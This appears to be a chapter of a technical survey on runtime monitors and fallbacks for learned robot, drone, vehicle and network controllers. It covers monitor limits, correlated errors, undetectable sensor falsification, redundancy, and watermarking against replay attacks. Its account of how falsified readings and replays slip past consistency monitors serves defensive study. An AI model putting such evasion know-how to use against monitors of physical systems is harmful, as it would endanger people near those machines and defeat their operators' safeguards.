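A drone can crash if its response to false sensor readings fails. Dash, Chen and colleagues argue in *Detection is not enough* that detecting false readings doesn't save the drone, and that an emergency landing abandons the mission. Their system PID-Piper (2021) is designed to finish the mission instead.

The drone's normal controller is a conventional one that corrects the error between the desired and measured state. When an attacker falsifies a reading, this controller keeps correcting an error that doesn't exist, and can tip the drone over. PID-Piper runs a neural network alongside it. The network uses the planned route and past and present sensor readings to compute what the commands should be. A sudden false value influences the network less because it also uses earlier readings. During an attack, the network's commands replace those of the normal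 controller.

This reverses the usual roles in Simplex, since the conventional controller is the one that needs supervision and the fallback is a neural network. Dash and colleagues trained the network on 30 missions and offer tests rather than a proof. They count a mission as successful if the vehicle ends up within about 5 metres of its target:

| Outcome under attack | Earlier method (2020) | PID-Piper |
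|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeded | 13% | 83% |
| Mission failed without a crash | 50% | 17% |
| Vehicle crashed or stalled | 37% | 0% |

In missions without attacks, PID-Piper took over unnecessarily in 10 per cent of cases, but all of those missions succeeded. Dash and colleagues count a needless takeover as a false positive only if the mission fails, so they report a rate of zero. The earlier method took over in 20 per cent of missions and half of those failed, which they report as 10 per cent. By the definition used for other monitors, PID-Piper's false-alarm rate would be 10 per cent per mission. Their definition is still useful because a needless takeover does little harm if the fallback can complete the task.

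The success rates also depend on the attack. In a later comparison by the same team, PID-Piper recovered every mission with one sensor under attack, 20 per cent with two, and none with three or more. The earlier method recovered 64 per cent with one sensor under attack, whereas it had reached 13 per cent in the first comparison. The team's newer system, DeLorean, identifies the sensors under attack, cuts them off and replays states recorded before the attack. It succeeded in 82 per cent of missions with five sensors under attack, though it assumes the attacker can reach the vehicle only within a limited area.

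### Replacing the learned controller

Developers often retrain learned controllers, and repeating the whole safety argument each time would take a lot of work. Simplex seems to avoid this because its guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback. Wan and colleagues work out when it does. Their paper is a draft with theorems and no experiments.

Letting a controller retry after a rejection can raise the risk that the monitor accepts an unsafe command. Suppose the monitor tests each command separately and has a 5 per cent chance of accepting an unsafe one, and the controller proposes another command after each rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, after ten attempts, and 92 per cent after fifty. If the monitor would either accept all the proposals or reject them all, retrying doesn't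 raise the risk. But developers who measured the 5 per cent with a controller that makes one proposal per step can't assume the same risk for a controller that makes fifty.

Wan and colleagues therefore require the monitor to determine the whole set of allowed commands, and to limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe command at all. The controller can then retry as often as it likes, since no choice from a safe set is unsafe. They also require that the controller has no other route to the actuators, and that a separate argument made at design time covers the fallback. Under these conditions, the probability of breaking the safety rule during a run is at most

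Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the monitor's estimated range of possible states. Each ε is the chance that the monitor's calculation goes wrong at one step, and η is the chance that the design-time argument fails. The controller doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for any controller, even a malicious one.

The sum of ε over all steps can be much larger than the other terms in the bound. Suppose Γ is 0.001, η is 0.002, and the vehicle drives for an hour with one decision per second. If the monitor calculates the allowed commands by a fixed rule that is never wrong, every ε is zero and the bound is 0.3 per cent. If the monitor's calculation has a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the 3,600 steps add 36 percentage points to the bound. For this reason, Wan and colleagues recommend using a fixed rule and confining all the uncertainty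 to the state estimate.

The controller monitor in the braking example can meet this requirement. If the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and the distance is between 25 and 27 metres, the monitor excludes acceleration because accelerating would be unsafe at 25 metres. Most of the learned checks don't meet it. Developers measure the checks' error rates with particular controllers, and a new controller may give commands that the check misclassifies. The conformal threshold in *CheckVLA* has the same limitation, since it comes from successful runs of one policy and the developers calibrated it separately for each trained version.

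Even a suitable monitor can't separate situations that look the same to its sensors. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of allowing an unsafe command in one situation, β is the chance of rejecting the same command in another where it is safe, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, acceleration is safe on a dry road and unsafe on a wet one. If the sensors can't tell wet from dry, δ is zero, and a monitor that allows acceleration on 90 per cent of dry roads must also allow it on at least 90 per cent of wet ones. If a rain sensor raises δ to 0.6, the minimum falls to 30 per cent. The vehicle can still drive safely by treating every road as wet, at the cost of braking earlier.

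The bound protects safety, but it does not ensure that the vehicle reaches its destination, because a badly retrained controller that keeps issuing acceleration commands near walls will trigger the fallback repeatedly and may prevent the vehicle from ever arriving.

A new controller can also make an old assumption matter for the first time. Suppose the old controller never drove faster than 10 m/s, and the brakes delivered 5 m/s² in all its runs. The new one drives at 20 m/s, where the brakes overheat and deliver less. The monitor still applies its inequality correctly and the proof needs no change, but the team has no evidence that the brake model holds at that speed. The team has to test the brakes again before the new controller drives.

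## Failures that leave both checks silent

A fallback takes over only after an alarm. When neither check raises one, it is tempting to reason like this:

- The command fits the readings.
- The next readings fit the command.
- So the system is working properly.

Both checks can stay silent while the robot does the wrong task, even if nobody tampers with the readings. A robot that should fetch the milk may reach for a can, close its hand at the right moment and lift. Each command is a good one for picking up the can, and the can rises as predicted. The checks can also miss faults in the commands or readings themselves, because they only establish that the monitor's reference models agreed with what happened. Those models may share the controller's mistakes or may have changed along with the machine.

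### The wrong task, done well

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, gave a simulated robot arm prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The policy, OpenVLA, had learned ten tasks in a single scene, so only the instruction determined which one to do. It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79 per cent) and stalled in the other 25. With ordinary instructions, it completed the task in 78 per cent of runs. None of the ten training instructions contains a negation, so the policy had no robot examples of how "not" should change its actions.

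Neither consistency check would be likely to raise an alarm here, because the nominal recordings contain this same movement in the same scene and the bowl moves as it should. Developers could add the instruction as another input to the sensor-to-command check, but if that check also learned from the ten instructions, it has no basis for evaluating a prohibition either.

Other tests also found that instructions had little influence. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When the experimenters removed the salad dressing, the robot still closed its hand where the dressing usually stood. A good world model would predict the hand closing on nothing, so the residual would be small.

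Such failures aren't rare. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorts two policies' failures by instruction, using one annotator's labels. The robot picked the wrong object in 25 per cent of cases with one policy and 22 per cent with the other. These figures exclude misunderstood descriptions, such as when "the middle bowl" means the middle one in a row on the table but the robot takes the one in the middle of the image.

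The behaviour treated as nominal can also be bad. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that closes a box but damages its lids. If developers count that run as a success and use it to set thresholds, the monitor may then ignore damaged lids. Agia and colleagues therefore manually removed successful runs that showed unacceptable behaviour before calibrating.

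### Monitoring progress on the task

A monitor needs a description of the intended goal to detect that a controller is pursuing the wrong one. Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, gives a vision-language model a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model then classifies the robot as still on course or failing. Sentinel runs this alongside STAC, the check on whether a policy's successive plans agree, and raises an alarm if either check detects a failure.

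In one simulated task, two robots had to place a cover over an object. Agia and colleagues moved the object to positions outside the training data, and the policy then usually put the cover in the wrong place, with steady and consistent plans. The table combines these runs with runs from familiar positions:

| Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 12% | 7% |
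| Vision-language model | 85% | 7% |
| Sentinel (both) | 88% | 11% |

Almost all the detection comes from the monitor that uses information about the task, but its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of vision-language model. The results in the table are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with several prompts combined. GPT-4o, given the same kind of video, raised false alarms on 95 per cent of successful runs in this task, but on only 11 per cent when the robots had to close a box. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a developer would still have to test the monitor on each new task.

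Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a vision-language model to recognise robot failures by comparing images from before and after each step with a description of that step. To create examples of failure from real recordings, they kept the images and changed the description, so that a robot correctly moving one object appears with an instruction to move another. Unlike the edits to the PushT sequences, this change preserves the relation between actuator commands and outcomes, so the examples closely resemble a robot that performs the wrong task competently.

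On three sets of real recordings, Guardian classified 77 to 86 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 66 to 80 per cent for GPT-4o with Sentinel's video prompt. Because Guardian needs an image taken after the step, it can detect a wrong object only after the robot has moved it, which is acceptable for a can of soup but less so for a full glass that could spill.

A monitor can track progress with fewer resources by reading it from the policy itself. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear formula that uses the internal activations of the policy π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains. If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the formula still gives 90 per cent remaining after 10, the robot is well behind, and the monitor raises an alarm. Fitting the formula requires only successful demonstrations.

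The test used 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector had caught 19 per cent of the failures by the middle of the episode and 64 per cent by the end. Two classifiers trained on failed runs as well as successful ones caught 72 and 77 per cent by the end. STAC had a ranking score of 0.48 on the same runs, which is no better than chance.

The formula responds when a robot gets stuck or falls behind. It's less clear that it would respond to a robot that finishes the wrong task on time, such as one that picks up the can instead of the milk.

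### When the monitor shares the controller's errors

Monitoring a policy's activations is fast because the policy has already computed them. The progress formula takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a separate vision-language model in the same tests. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes a classifier on a policy's internal features that was more accurate than a vision-language monitor and over 2,000 times faster. But such a monitor relies on the policy's own representation of the scene and the goal, including any mistakes in it.

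Srivastava and Aqlan trained a probe to read the goal from OpenVLA's activations, and it gave similar results for "X" and "not X". It flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did something forbidden, but also all 25 in which the robot stalled and did nothing forbidden, so it was no better than a rule that searches the instruction for the word "not". Monitors designed to detect failure did worse. One based on the policy's uncertainty between actions flagged 21 per cent of those 95 runs, and one that estimates success from the activations flagged 7 per cent.

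When the instruction was changed in the middle of a run, the robot obeyed the new one only 35 per cent of the time. The goal probe had a ranking score of 0.88 for separating runs in which the robot disobeyed from runs in which it obeyed, within the same pair of tasks. A separate classifier that received only the camera image and the words of the instruction scored 0.87, so access to the policy's internals gave the monitor almost no advantage in this test. All of these results come from one policy in one simulated scene.

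A monitor can share the controller's errors without reading its activations, simply by learning from the same data. Suppose a controller gives a wrong command in 5 per cent of situations, and the reference model of the sensor-to-command check also makes a mistake in 5 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of situations. If they always coincide, both are wrong in 5 per cent, and where they make the same mistake the check raises no alarm. In general, with an error rate p for each and a correlation ρ between the errors, the share of situations in which both are wrong is

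p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of only 0.3 already gives 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times the figure for independent errors.

Measured correlations between robot policies and their monitors are hard to find, but the image experiment by Fridman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how correlated the errors of separately trained networks can be. If ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had made their errors independently, both would have been wrong on 7.3 per cent of the images. The published disagreement rates imply that both were wrong on about 20 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. In slightly more than half of those cases the two networks gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error. A comparison would have caught the remaining cases, because the wrong answers differed.

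If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.65, both models in the driving example are wrong in 3.3 per cent of situations. This is only an illustration, since image classifiers may be a poor guide to steering. A developer who multiplies the two error rates without measuring how often the errors coincide could underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of ten.

Shared features don't always explain these failures. On a real robot that poured coffee beans, the progress formula had a ranking score of 0.26, worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the policy's activations may hardly change when a few beans spill. But another detector that used the same activations scored 0.74 on this task, and the formula itself scored 0.84 when they trained it on other tasks, so the activations evidently contained some information about the spill. With only 20 runs of the task,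 chance may also have affected the results.

### World models trained mostly on success

Robot recordings consist largely of successful runs, so a world model has few examples of what happens when a grasp goes wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, measured the effect on simulated grasps, about half of them related to failures. They tracked points on each object and averaged the distance between predicted and actual positions. Copying the first frame, as if nothing moved, gave an error of 9.38 pixels. Of five pretrained world models, the best reached 8.40, and two were worse than the copy. The predicted objects tended to stay near their starting positions even when the real objects tipped over or slid away.

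To provide the missing examples, Zhao and colleagues took successful grasps in simulation and shifted the hand, rotated it, or changed when it closed. The resulting 62,000 runs include about 13,600 related to failures. They further trained three of the models on a selection in which almost half the segments came from failed runs. In a second version, they added training objectives that emphasise the contact area and track points on the object's surface.

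| World model | Object error before | After training on the simulated runs | With the added objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |

Additional training on failure data reduced Cosmos3 Nano's error by 28 per cent overall and by 35 per cent on objects that weren't in that training. It also improved DreamDojo's predictions of the gripper, but made its predictions of the objects worse.

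Part of the improvement could come from more training on simulated grasps of any kind. A separate comparison kept the kind of training fixed and changed only the mix of data. On failed attempts in which the gripper had closed or partly closed, a model trained only on successful holding had an error of 12.78 pixels. Replacing half of its training data with failed attempts of this kind reduced the error to 10.48 pixels. The error on successful holding rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels.

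Zhao and colleagues also compared pairs of runs with the same starting image but different commands, measuring how well Cosmos3 Nano predicted the difference between the two outcomes. Before the additional training, its error was 7.35 on their scale, worse than the 6.06 for copying the first frame, which predicts no difference. After the training, its error was 4.17. A monitor built on the original model would have had little basis for telling a good grasp from a bad one.

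They didn't test a monitor, and the effect on one depends on what it does with the prediction. In an invented example, a good grasp lifts a mug by 10 centimetres and a misaligned one leaves it on the table:

| World model | Good grasp: predicted rise | Good grasp: residual | Misaligned grasp: predicted rise | Misaligned grasp: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 10 cm | 0 | 10 cm | −10 cm |
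| Always predicts no movement | 0 | 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always predicts success is useful for the command-to-sensor check because its prediction is wrong when the mug stays on the table. The model that predicts no movement is useless for this check because a failed grasp matches its prediction exactly. Its residual is also large in every successful run, so the calibrated threshold has to be above 10 centimetres.

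The accurate model also triggers no alarm. The hand was in the wrong place, so the model correctly predicted that nothing would rise, and nothing did. The plant responded correctly to a faulty command. A better world model can therefore make the consistency check miss failures that a naive one would have caught.

If the monitor instead judges the predicted outcome before the robot moves, the ranking reverses. The accurate model predicts that the mug will stay on the table, so the monitor can flag the failure, whereas the model that always predicts success leads it to approve every grasp. Liu and colleagues used this approach in simulated tasks with OpenVLA. Adding the predicted outcome to a detector that uses only the current image raised balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.77 and brought the average alarm forward from 45 to 33 per cent of the way through the run, counting missed failures as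 100 per cent.

That approach needs examples of failures to learn from, and these are hard to collect and label. The results in *RoboMonitor* suggest how much they matter. When its developers increased the number of labelled episodes from 52 to 100, average precision in detecting failures rose from 0.46 to 0.72, while accuracy in recognising the stage of the task barely changed, from 93.1 to 93.6 per cent.

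### Wear that becomes normal

Even a monitor that was accurate when new can miss a fault because of how it is maintained. Suppose the toy vehicle's steering wears out slowly. One unit of command originally shifts the vehicle by 0.5 metres, and this falls by 0.01 metres each month. The threshold for the offset residual is 0.05 metres, and every test uses a command of −0.8 at y = 1. One team keeps the original reference model. Another refits it every month to the latest drives, so it is never more than a month out of date.

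| Month | Shift per unit of command | Residual, original model | Residual, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 m | 0.008 m | 0.008 m |
| 7 | 0.43 m | 0.056 m | 0.008 m |
| 25 | 0.25 m | 0.200 m | 0.008 m |

The original model triggers an alarm in month 7, but the refitted model never does, even though the steering loses half its effect after about two years, the same loss as on the slippery floor. The sensor-to-command check doesn't help, because the controller still gives the right command for every offset. If developers also retrain that check on the controller's own recent drives, it will also accept any errors the controller has developed.

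The model still needs refitting at times, because new tyres or a heavier load also change the vehicle's response. Developers can keep the old models and measure how much the new one differs from them. For the toy vehicle, they can record a single number each month and set a limit on its total change since the steering was new. A neural network has no single number to track, but developers can give its first and latest versions the same readings and commands and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ by more than the monthly updates should explain, someone needs to inspect the steering before the new model goes into use.

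### What the absence of an alarm is worth

A run without an alarm is still more likely to have succeeded than an unmonitored run, provided the monitor raises alarms in a larger share of failed runs than of successful ones.

The progress formula detects 64 per cent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, the monitor misses 72 of the failures and raises no alarm in 760 of the 800 successes. Failures therefore make up 8.7 per cent of the 832 runs without an alarm, compared with 20 per cent of all runs.

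In general, if p is the chance of failure beforehand, r the share of failures detected and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of failure after no alarm is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same calculation for the misplaced cover shows how much depends on the kind of failure:

| Monitor and task | Failures detected | False-alarm rate | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after no alarm |
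|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress formula, simulated tasks | 64% | 5% | 20% | 8.7% |
| STAC, misplaced cover | 12% | 7% | 20% | 19.1% |
| Sentinel, misplaced cover | 88% | 11% | 20% | 3.3% |

The absence of a STAC alarm is almost no evidence about whether the cover is in the right place. If a monitor raises an alarm equally often in failed and successful runs, the absence of an alarm can't help distinguish them, however many runs pass without one.

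An overall detection rate can hide this. Suppose that 100 of the 200 failures are dropped objects and the other 100 are wrong objects, and that the monitor detects 90 per cent of the drops but only 5 per cent of the wrong objects. With the same false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 865 runs pass without an alarm, including 10 with a dropped object and 95 with a wrong one. The failure rate among these runs is 12 per cent, down from 20 per cent across all runs, but nine out of ten of the remaining failures are wrong objects. Someone who can inspect only a few of these runs should check whether the robot picked up the right object.

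## Falsified readings and what no monitor can detect

Suppose the toy vehicle's sensor reads 0.5 metres too high from the moment it starts up, either because someone has tampered with it or because an installer mounted it half a metre too far to one side. The vehicle starts 0.5 metres from the centreline, and the sensor reports 1:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
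| True offset | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.284 | −0.5 |
| Reported offset | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Command | −0.8 | −0.48 | −0.288 | −0.173 | 0 |

A healthy vehicle that starts at an offset of 1 produces the same reported offsets and commands. Each command is −0.8 times the reported offset, and each new report is the old one plus half the command. Both residuals therefore stay at zero while the vehicle with falsified readings settles half a metre from the centreline. A better reference model can't help, because this one is already perfect. A novelty detector doesn't help either, because every reported offset is ordinary.

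If the error begins during the drive, the monitor can detect it only at the first false reading. The reported offset jumps by 0.5 metres, which produces a residual of 0.5, and the residuals return to zero from the next reading on. An error present from the start produces no jump, but the monitor could still detect it using information from outside the readings. For example, if the vehicle always starts from a dock on the centreline, a first report of 0.5 reveals the error.

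### Two histories with the same readings

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general condition. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces could also have come from normal operation with another starting state:

y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y(x, a, t) is the reading at time t when the plant starts in state x and the attacker adds the signal a. The right-hand side is the reading with no attack. For the biased sensor, x₁ is 0.5, a is a constant 0.5, and x₂ is 1.

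A monitor computes its answer from the readings, so if an attacked drive and a normal one produce identical readings, it gives the same answer for both. If it raises an alarm in the attacked drive, it also raises a false alarm in the normal one, and more computing power or a better algorithm can't change this.

For a linear plant, the condition also shows which false signals stay hidden. The effects of different causes add up in such a plant, so the normal drive can be subtracted from the attacked one. This leaves a drive in which the attack and some starting state cancel, so the reading is zero throughout. If the attacker can change only the sensor, a hidden false signal must change over time as the plant's readings would without commands.

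The toy vehicle stays where it is when the command is zero, so a constant error is invisible. Now suppose the corridor floor is slightly dished, and the vehicle rolls a tenth of the way back to the centreline between readings:

y(next) = 0.9y + 0.5u

A constant error of 0.5 metres now leaves a residual of 0.05 at every reading. To go undetected, the error would have to shrink by 10 per cent per reading, so it would soon be harmless.

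Pasqualetti and colleagues assume a linear plant without noise, a monitor that knows the model exactly, and an attacker who knows the model and the plant's full state. The argument about identical readings also applies to nonlinear systems such as a car or a robot arm. The method for calculating the hidden signals works only for linear systems, and it may be impossible to list those signals for a plant with a learned model.

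Some monitors, including some used in power grids, only compare sensor readings taken at the same moment. They can't detect any attack on the plant's motion as long as the sensors report that motion truthfully. The command-to-sensor check uses the plant's dynamics, which makes an attacker's task much harder.

In a companion paper with the same title, Pasqualetti and colleagues design a monitor that detects every attack through a given set of channels, provided that none of those attacks meets the condition above and the monitor is given the starting state. Without the starting state, the monitor has to begin with an estimate that improves over time, and it may miss a false signal that fades at least as fast as the error in that estimate.

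### How many sensors it takes

A second offset sensor on the toy vehicle would report 0.5 where the biased one reports 1. The disagreement triggers an alarm, but the monitor can't determine which sensor is wrong, so it can't determine the vehicle's position. If a third sensor also reports 0.5, the monitor can use the majority reading.

A monitor can recover the plant's state despite q corrupted channels (streams of readings) if the state remains recoverable after removing any 2q channels. For q = 1, removing two channels from a vehicle with two offset sensors leaves none. With three sensors, one remains, and one correct sensor is enough to locate the vehicle. Tolerating two corrupted offset sensors requires five in total.

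The factor of two comes from the number of explanations. When the two sensors report 1 and 0.5, the vehicle may be at 0.5 with a false first sensor, or at 1 with a false second sensor. Each explanation has one false channel, so together they have two. In general, two explanations with q false channels each have at most 2q between them, and the remaining channels are correct under both. If those remaining channels determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

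Three sensors aren't always enough for q = 1. Suppose the third sensor measures only how far the vehicle has moved sideways since the last reading. The two offset sensors always differ by 0.5, so they show the same movement, and the third sensor matches both. If the monitor removes the two offset sensors, only the movements remain, and these don't determine where the vehicle started. Developers therefore have to test what each remaining set of channels can recover.

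### Trusted counters in a mobile network

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, preprint, September 2026) applies this condition to a learned controller that shifts load between the radio cells of a mobile phone network. As in Simplex, a monitor hands control to a fallback when a cell's load gets close to its limit. Many of the readings come from phones, which an attacker can own. Others come from counters inside the base stations. A phone can influence these readings by generating real traffic, but it can't falsify them.

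The main example has six cells in a ring, where a change of load in one cell affects its neighbours. Each cell has one channel of phone reports, and two of the cells also have a trusted counter. With the counters in opposite cells, the monitor tolerates only one corrupt channel. A load pattern like this one shows why it can't tolerate two:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
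| Load relative to target | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trusted counter | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Cells 1 and 4 each lie between a cell with too much load and a cell with too little. The two influences cancel, so both trusted counters keep reading zero while the pattern grows. Only the phone channels of the other four cells show it. If the channels of cells 2 and 3 falsely read zero, either the pattern is real and those two channels are false, or the network is normal and the channels of cells 5 and 6 are false, as far as the monitor can determine. Both explanations involve two corrupt channels, so the monitor can't distinguish them.

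With a third trusted counter, the counters alone determine the load in every cell. If an attacker could corrupt any channel, including the counters, the monitor would tolerate two corrupt channels. If the attacker can corrupt only the phone channels, the monitor tolerates corruption of all six, because it no longer needs them. With the two opposite counters, the monitor tolerates only one corrupt channel, even if the attacker can reach only the phones. The position of the counters matters as well as their number. Al-Eryani's placement method needs only two counters for this ring, in neighbouring cells, because no hidden pattern is zero in both.

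The monitor also doesn't need to recover the whole state, only to determine how close the plant is to its safety limit. If the operator's limit applies to the total load of the six cells, the pattern in the table is harmless, because its values add up to zero. With two opposite counters, the monitor can then tolerate three corrupt channels instead of one. With a limit on a single cell it can tolerate two, and with a limit on three alternating cells still only one. Al-Eryani repeated the comparison on 32 simulated networks. A limit on the total load raised the tolerable number in 78 per cent of them, but never in networks whose cells form a one-way chain.

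When too many channels are corrupt, the monitor can still keep the network safe by checking every explanation of the readings and switching to the fallback as soon as any of them puts the load deviation close to the limit. In a simulation with a limit of 1, the deviation reached 52.9 when the monitor relied on the attacker's preferred explanation, but stayed below 0.6 when it considered all of them. However, this lets the attacker force the fallback at will, so the learned controller may rarely run. Wan and colleagues' inequality describes a similar choice between accepting unsafe commands and rejecting safe ones.

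Al-Eryani proves the exact condition only for noise-free readings and a fallback that reacts without delay. With noise, the monitor can only narrow the state to a range, and if that range is too wide, the fallback runs even when nothing is wrong. The results come from linear simulations, so a real network may behave differently. It may also be harder to deceive, because the attack requires an accurate model of the plant. An error of 1 per cent in the attacker's model made the deception visible above the assumed noise in 92 per cent of random trials, and an error of 0.5 per cent did so in 76 per cent.

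### A secret signal in the commands

A replay attack needs no model. The attacker records the readings during a normal drive and later feeds them to the controller in place of the real ones. The toy controller responds to the recorded readings with the same commands as before. Each command fits its reading, and each recorded reading fits the command before it, so both checks pass even if the real vehicle is somewhere else.

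Watermarking is a defence against this. At every step, the machine's own software adds a small random value to the command. The monitor knows the value and includes it in its prediction, but the attacker doesn't know it. Suppose the watermark e on the toy vehicle is either +0.1 or −0.1. In a genuine drive the vehicle responds to it, and the residual is zero. A recording contains the response to an old watermark, e′, so the residual is

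0.5(e′ − e)

| Watermark now | Watermark in the recording | Residual | Residual × watermark now |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.01 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages −0.005 during a replay and zero in a genuine drive. This difference is detectable despite noise, because bumps in the floor are unrelated to the watermark and their effects average out. If the bumps typically shift the vehicle by 0.05 metres per reading, the chance variation in the average over 100 readings is about 0.0007 during a replay, a seventh of the difference. Robot policies that choose their actions partly at random may already have some of this protection, since they won't repeat the recorded commands exactly.

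*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to linear plants in general. Its monitor tests whether the residuals are as large as normal noise would make them and whether they are unrelated to the watermark. In some plants a command takes several readings to show its effect, so the monitor has to compare each residual with the watermark from that many readings earlier. In one example with a delay of two readings, an older test that looks back only one accepts a sensor signal with no connection to the real plant.

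They prove that if both tests hold in the long run, the average square of the false signal is zero. The proof covers attackers who pass on a fixed share of the true readings and add readings from an imaginary vehicle steered by the same controller. It doesn't cover the biased toy sensor, which passes both tests even though its error is always 0.5 and the average square is 0.25. The guarantee also permits an attack that lasts for a minute and then stops, because its average square over unlimited time is zero.

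The tests can fail when the plant model omits a disturbance. Hespanhol and colleagues simulated a car in gradually changing wind. When the plant model omitted the wind, the tests couldn't distinguish attacked drives from normal ones, but they could once the team added the wind to the model.

### Watermarks on real and simulated machines

A watermark makes the machine slightly less precise, because it disturbs every command. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, measured this on a Segway robot that drove down a 16-metre hallway 40 times with the watermark and 40 times without. The average position error rose from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres, which is small in a hallway but might matter for a robot that has to insert a plug. Porter and colleagues report that the watermark consistently exposed attacks missed by three conventional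 detectors, including a cumulative sum.

Two years later, Porter, Dey and colleagues extended the method to vehicles that turn and change speed, in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020). They tested it on a rover a tenth the size of a car, driven around a 38.8-metre track at up to 1.8 metres per second. They started a replay attack 15 seconds into each of 20 drives, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent. Their plot shows the score above the threshold as the attack continues, but they give no detection times. They also ran 200 attacked drives of a simulated full-size car, with similar results.

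The Segway and the rover had conventional controllers and a few numerical readings, such as position and speed. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark on a learned controller that relies on a camera to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target while a human arm moves nearby. The monitor converts each image into 64 features and predicts the features of the next four images from the watermarked commands. A second learned network adjusts the strength of the watermark during the task.

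| Result in 30 episodes each | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay detected after it began, with no earlier alarm | 0 | 29 |
| False alarm in a normal episode | 0 | 6 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds. The six false alarms are a serious problem, since a robot that stops unnecessarily in one episode out of five would be little use in a factory. The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. The monitor calculates the probability of a replay from the extra scatter expected in the residuals during one, and in the published formula all of that scatter comes from the watermark. If the team set the watermark to zero in that formula, the probability couldn't have risen whatever the camera showed. A fairer comparison would give the monitor without a watermark its own alarm rule.

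In a separate test, an alarm triggered a fallback that slowed the robot to a stop using only the joint sensors, which were assumed to be out of the attacker's reach. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replay episodes without the fallback and in none with it. In two episodes, the robot stopped before the replay had begun.

### Why a watermark doesn't expose every attack

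These results seem to conflict with a theorem by Pasqualetti and colleagues. They prove that adding test signals to the plant doesn't help a monitor in the worst case, even if the attacker doesn't know the signals. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of the response to the test signal and the response to everything else, so an attack that was hidden without the test signal stays hidden with it.

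The biased sensor shows how both results can be true. It still reports every movement of the vehicle, including the small ones the watermark causes, so the residual stays at zero. During a replay, the readings no longer depend on how the vehicle is moving, so the response to the current watermark disappears. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that replay isn't the worst possible attack.

A watermark is still useful because it can expose replay, an easy attack that requires no knowledge of the plant. An attacker generally needs a good model of the plant to add a changing false signal unnoticed, and Al-Eryani's trials suggest that even small errors in the model are often visible. But a watermark can't reveal a sensor that was off by a constant amount from the start. To detect that offset, the toy vehicle needs a known starting position or enough other sensors.

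### The worst undetected deviation

Because sensor readings are noisy, a monitor has to allow some residual, the gap between predicted and measured readings. A false signal can go undetected if it keeps the residual within that allowance. A detection rate from staged attacks doesn't show how much harm such a signal could do, because the rate depends on which attacks the testers chose. The control-invariant monitor of Choi and colleagues detected every staged attack, but one drone's threshold would tolerate a steady gap of several degrees. Security researchers have evaded monitors of this kind in tests.

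Urbina and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed another measure, in which the largest deviation an undetected adversary could cause is plotted against the average time between false alarms. The measure assumes that the adversary knows the monitor and makes the best use of that knowledge. A good monitor allows only a small deviation even when its false alarms are rare.

For the toy vehicle, suppose that the sensor delivers ten readings a second and that normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. The monitor raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds the threshold. In the worst case, the false part of the reading grows by the full threshold each time:

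| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Largest undetected growth in one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.063 m | 0.63 m |
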